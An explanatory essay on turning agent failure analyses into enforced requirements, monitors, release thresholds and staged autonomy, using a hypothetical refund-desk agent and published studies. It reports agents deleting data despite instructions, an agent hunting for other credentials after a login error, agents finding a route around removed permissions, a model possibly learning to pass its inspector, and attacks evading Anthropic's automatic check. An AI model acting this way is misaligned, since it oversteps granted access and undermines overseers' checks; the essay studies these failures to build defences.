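A Replit user declared a code freeze, and the agent at PocketOS had instructions not to run destructive commands. Neither rule prevented a deletion, because both agents were still able to delete. A failure analysis changes the design when its findings become requirements that software outside the model enforces. The team then has to test and monitor that enforcement, since a check can stop working without anyone noticing.

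### From a private appointment to two rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* works through the early part of this process for a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as an existing meeting with a colleague. The user lets the agent move the meeting, but the agent then reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as designed.

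The analysis uses STPA, so it starts from losses. Here, a leak could cost the user their privacy, and the other attendees could miss a change to the event. To prevent these losses, notification emails shall contain only essential event details, with no private reasons for the change unless the user authorises them, and the agent shall promptly notify all other attendees of a change.

A model could interpret "essential" and "promptly" in many ways, so the researchers turn the requirements into rules that a program can check:

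- **Data flow:** event details are private to the people attending, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain information that its recipient isn't allowed to see.
- **Order:** after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

A program outside the model would enforce the rules in four tiers:

| Tier | What the program does | Calendar example |
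|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private details in an email to someone who isn't attending |
| Require | Insists on a further action | A notification after each change |
| Allow | Lets the action through without a question | The first notification to each attendee |
| Ask | Waits for the user's decision | Private information that the user may want to share |

The program needs information about what each tool can do and how sensitive its data is, but MCP offers only optional hints. The proposed design therefore requires labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether anyone has verified its output. A label can also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user. The scheme depends on correct labels, since the program would let the medical appointment through if it were labeled "public".

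The two rules can also conflict. The most cautious policy blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so it could never send the notifications that the order rule requires. The paper's more flexible option avoids this by removing unrelated events from the context before the model writes the email.

The researchers described the design in Alloy, a language based on formal logic, and had its analyser search all sequences of steps up to a fixed size. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were in place. The design still allowed harmless work, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

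This result applies to the logical description of the agent. A leak could still exist in a longer sequence than the analyser searched, and a real system could have wrong labels or a tool call that bypasses the program meant to intercept it. The researchers hadn't yet built that program, and the check didn't involve a language model or a real calendar.

### Three failures at the refund desk

The same process gives the shop a design for three of the failures in its worksheet:

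| Failure mode | Requirement | Prevention | Detection | Recovery | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order record arrives incomplete | The payment service shall reject any refund above the balance owed | The service compares each request with its own payment records | Daily count of rejected refunds | The agent rereads the order or passes the case to staff | Cut records at different points and look for overpayments in the database |
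| The confirmation of a refund gets lost | Each refund shall take effect at most once | The runtime gives each refund a fixed ID and reuses it for retries | Alarm for ledger entries still open after ten minutes | The runtime looks up the ID before it resends anything | Drop confirmations and crash the runtime, then count refunds and open entries |
| An email goes to a customer with the same name | The runtime shall send order details only to the customer who placed the order | The runtime fills in the address, so the agent can't choose one | Daily comparison of sent emails with orders | Staff inform both customers, but nobody can recall the email | Create two customers with the same name and check both inboxes |

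Ordinary software prevents the failures in all three rows, so testers can check much of it without running the model. If the balance is $80, the payment service should always accept a request for $80.00 and reject one for $80.01. Testers still need to run the agent to see how it responds to a rejection. It might pass the case to staff or tell the customer that the money is on its way. Its response varies between runs, so testers need to repeat these tests many times.

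The email row has the weakest recovery, so the shop should spend the most effort on preventing that failure.

### Remove, limit, check or ask?

If the agent doesn't need a capability, the shop should remove it. The refund agent has no need for the script tool that could reach the payment key. For the capabilities that remain, the choice of control depends mainly on how much an action could cost and whether anyone can undo it:

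| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Allow it and keep a record | Limit it and check each request |
| Can't be undone | Limit it and check each request | Ask a person, or remove it after all |

A $60 refund is hard to recover, but the loss is small, so a limit and an automatic check are enough. A person reviews a $450 refund. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) makes similar distinctions for agents that manage servers. These agents can read data and propose changes without approval. On live systems, changes need approval and the software refuses deletions. On development systems, changes go through automatically and deletions need approval. Each approval covers one exact tool call and then expires, so an agent can't use it for something else.

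*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled project as an example of a reversible system, and an agent that controls an industrial chemical process as an example of an irreversible one. In practice, an action is reversible only if the recovery method works, so the shop should restore a deleted order in a test before it classifies deletion as reversible.

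Asking a person to approve actions is a weak control when the requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

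The testers stopped only six commands that the automatic check had missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code than in a paid study. The commands were also obvious, and the same product did worse on the subtler unneeded calls that Sharma and colleagues tested.

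People look more closely at some approval requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The refund desk could likewise show staff a whole $450 claim with its evidence, instead of asking them to approve each lookup and email.

### Which alarms should people see?

Monitors can also produce more alarms than staff can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* sorts them by severity on a four-level scale adapted from a US military safety standard:

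| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automatic processing and escalate |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or omit something important | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Little effect | Automatic handling |

The full method, adapted from FMEA, also factors in how likely a failure is and how widely it would spread, but the experiment used severity alone. The researchers ran an unfinished auditing agent 220 times on invented company documents, and the monitors produced 10,453 findings. The rules sent 243 of these to people and left the rest to automatic tracking, which cut the number for review by a factor of 43.

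But 220 of the 243 came from an error in the test environment, which counted hidden system files as missing documents, leaving 23 findings about the agent. The reduction is also weak evidence that people saw the right findings, because the researchers had assigned severity levels to the monitors in advance. For 100 companies, they had prepared one clean set of documents and one with a deliberate error, and the monitors responded the same way to both.

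Most of these results come from one defect, which is that the agent read every document as an invoice. This produced 10,057 findings and hid the deliberate errors. Each finding was rated only "marginal", but together they showed that the agent couldn't do its job. The shop should therefore group alarms by cause before rating them. For example, a bug in the order service that shortens 5,000 records should count as one problem, rated by the worst outcome it could cause.

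### How a delivery company changed its refund agent

The best-documented case of failure analysis changing a live agent comes from Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Its agent handles refunds, missing items and late orders in seven regions. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company set out to replace the agent's model, GPT-5.4, with a smaller one of its own.

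An outside model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock, and a separate reviewer challenges each suspected failure. For a confirmed failure, the system then looks for the cause, where possible by replaying the case with a different model, policy or tool. The cause determines the repair:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model's decision | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| The policy or instructions | Rewrite them |
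| A tool or the runtime | Fix the software |
| The inspection | Correct the inspector and discard its verdict |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Restore the service |

Sorting failures by cause matters because training a model on failures caused by a broken tool could teach it to work around the tool. When the model is at fault, the system finds the model's first wrong decision and writes a minimal correction using only information available to the model at that point. In training, one copy of the model receives the diagnosis and correction, and a second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions without receiving either.

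Over five rounds, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from 36 to 11 of 559 cases, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of cases resolved correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4. On live traffic, customer satisfaction with the new model went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could be due to chance. For refunds and compensation, satisfaction was still 3.3 points below GPT-5.4, based on few ratings.

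The drop from 36 failures to 11 is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the improvement. The same inspection procedure finds failures for training and grades new versions, so the model may partly have learned to pass the inspection. Engineers also repaired the surrounding software between versions. There was no comparison group without the search for causes, so it is unclear how much that step contributed.

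Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents that helped shape more than 20 default rules for the automatic check. In one incident, an agent hit a login error and searched the computer for other credentials, much like the agent at PocketOS. The check is now supposed to block such searches.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, later gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on a second set of attacks that the developers had not seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second set provides better evidence than a retest of the original examples because it shows that the repair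 also worked on new attacks.

### When is a new version good enough?

The shop needs a release threshold for each requirement. It might require no double refunds in 300 runs with lost confirmations, no misdirected test emails, and correct handling of at least 85% of ordinary cases without staff. The last threshold guards against an agent that makes few mistakes because it attempts little of the work. Jiang and colleagues accidentally produced such an agent when they tried a different training method. The agent handed conversations to staff at once and had a failure rate of 1.88%, but it resolved only 15.1% of cases correctly.

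To rule out such versions, they combine the share of cases resolved correctly (A) with the rate of confirmed failures (B), both in percent:

S = ½ × [A + (100 − B)]

A new version must score at least as high as the current one, hold up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4 and receive a person's approval. Because the score, S, is an average, a gain on one measure can hide a loss on the other. The fifth round raised S from 95.53 to 96.07 even though correct resolutions fell by about one percentage point. That loss may be acceptable for fewer bad conversations, but the shop wouldn't accept more misdirected emails in exchange for faster refunds.

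Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, use a stricter rule for an agent at the Canadian bank BMO that checks documents in mortgage applications. For every category of case c, a candidate must satisfy:

pass rate(c, candidate) ≥ (1 − ε) × pass rate(c, starting version)

Here ε is a small tolerance. If ε is 5% and the starting version passes 90% of a category, the candidate must pass at least 85.5%. The comparison is always with the version at the start of a maintenance round. If each candidate only had to come within 5% of the one before it, ten successive 5% declines could reduce the pass rate to about 60% of its original value (0.95 to the tenth power). The bank's system also reruns a sample of cases that earlier rounds fixed, to catch updates that bring back old failures.

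An agent that passes these tests can be released in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a stress test in an isolated environment, then a trial on a small share of live traffic with a quick way to return to the old version.

### Adding autonomy in stages

An agent's freedom to act alone can grow in the same gradual way. The refund agent might start by drafting refunds for staff to send, then issue refunds up to $60, and later up to $200. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes separate levels for each skill, so good work on refunds wouldn't earn the agent more freedom with email. A promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's authorisation, while a demotion happens automatically when quality falls. This suits the shop because a mistaken promotion could lose customers money or compromise their privacy, while an unnecessary demotion takes up some staff time.

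*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and ties each to measurable evidence. An agent would lose its level if, for example, a model upgrade pushed its rate of unverified claims above a threshold.

There is little evidence yet that these staged-autonomy designs reduce harm. At least one deployed system has stayed at an intermediate stage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific computing jobs, reports that no type of action has moved to full autonomy. The agents can edit files in the user's working directories without asking, but they need the user's confirmation for every job they submit.

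### Which changes require a retest?

A test result applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that the testers used. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds memory, skills, subagents and the runtime to the changes that can undermine an agent's authorisation. The authorisation can also become unsuitable when the agent stays the same but a service it depends on gets worse. For the refund desk, the rules might be:

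| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model | All reference tasks, fault tests and past incidents |
| Instructions or summarising method | Reference tasks, and long conversations that test whether rules survive |
| Tool or data format | That tool's fault tests, and every rule about data passing through it |
| Permission | The list of what the agent can do, plus recorded and new requests |
| Shop policy | New cases written from the new policy |
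| Customers or outside services | Live monitoring first, then tests under the new conditions |

Changing an agent's prompts can cause negative flips, just as updating its model can. In *AgentFixer* (2026), revised prompts for an agent running on GPT-4o fixed ten tasks and broke one that had worked before.

Recorded requests make it easy to examine a change in permissions. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a simulated refund agent that attempted 847 actions. The policy allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. Replaying the record with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000 showed that 89 of the denied actions would have been allowed.

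But a replay can't show what would have happened next. If a $900 refund succeeds, the agent may take different steps afterwards, and customers may start asking for more. The shop therefore also needs new runs, including when it removes a permission, because the agent may find another route, as the agents in the joint testing exercise did when they started Python from the command line.

### Do checks cause failures of their own?

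Every check takes time and can go wrong. The full set of recovery safeguards that Xu tested cut throughput to about a seventh. Anthropic reports that its automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Claude Code makes these blocks tolerable by telling the agent the reason and letting it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

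A broken check can be worse than none, because people rely on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies eight weeks of incidents in a personal assistant with 827 automatic checks. For months, 67 of the checks had tested nothing, because the software looked for their code in the wrong place, ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. In another incident, a repair meant to make failed steps retry caused 20 scripts to stop halfway without an error.

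Adding a second agent as a supervisor can also help less than expected. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a small office shop and gave too many discounts, so the company appointed another agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the manager's poor judgment partly to both agents running on the same model. Making the shop agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although the company had also upgraded the model and given the agent better tools.

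These problems are a reason to test each check and keep the number of checks small. Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking each rule to see whether its check responded. The shop could send its payment service an excessive refund every night and raise an alarm if the service accepts it. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) drops a check that fires on too many ordinary calls, on the grounds that real violations are rare.

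### Can a finite list cover an open-ended system?

An agent can take more paths than anyone could list, and there is strong evidence that lists of checks based on past failures miss new ones. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them, and in 12 cases they didn't cover that kind of problem at all. Such lists are good at stopping repeats. By Wu's own assessment of a single system, checks added afterwards would block a recurrence of 13 of the 15 incidents.

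Rules prevent more repeat mistakes when they apply more broadly. Two days after Wu added a missing line of code to one script, the same mistake appeared in eight others. Wu then began writing rules for whole types of mistake and scanning all the code for violations. None of the mistakes covered by these scans had recurred by the end of the study, though some of the scans were only weeks old.

Limits on authority, such as the daily cap on refunds, also limit the damage from failures that nobody has predicted. The shop can make the system less open-ended too, by removing the script tool. A refund agent without it has fewer ways to fail than one that can run any program. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* focuses on single-task agents because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything.

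New kinds of failure will still get through, so somebody has to notice them. In Wu's study, about 70% of the silent failures were found by a person reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, while the automatic checks reported no problem. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for this reading. At the refund desk, a staff member could read 20 finished conversations each week and compare what the agent told each customer with what the shop paid.
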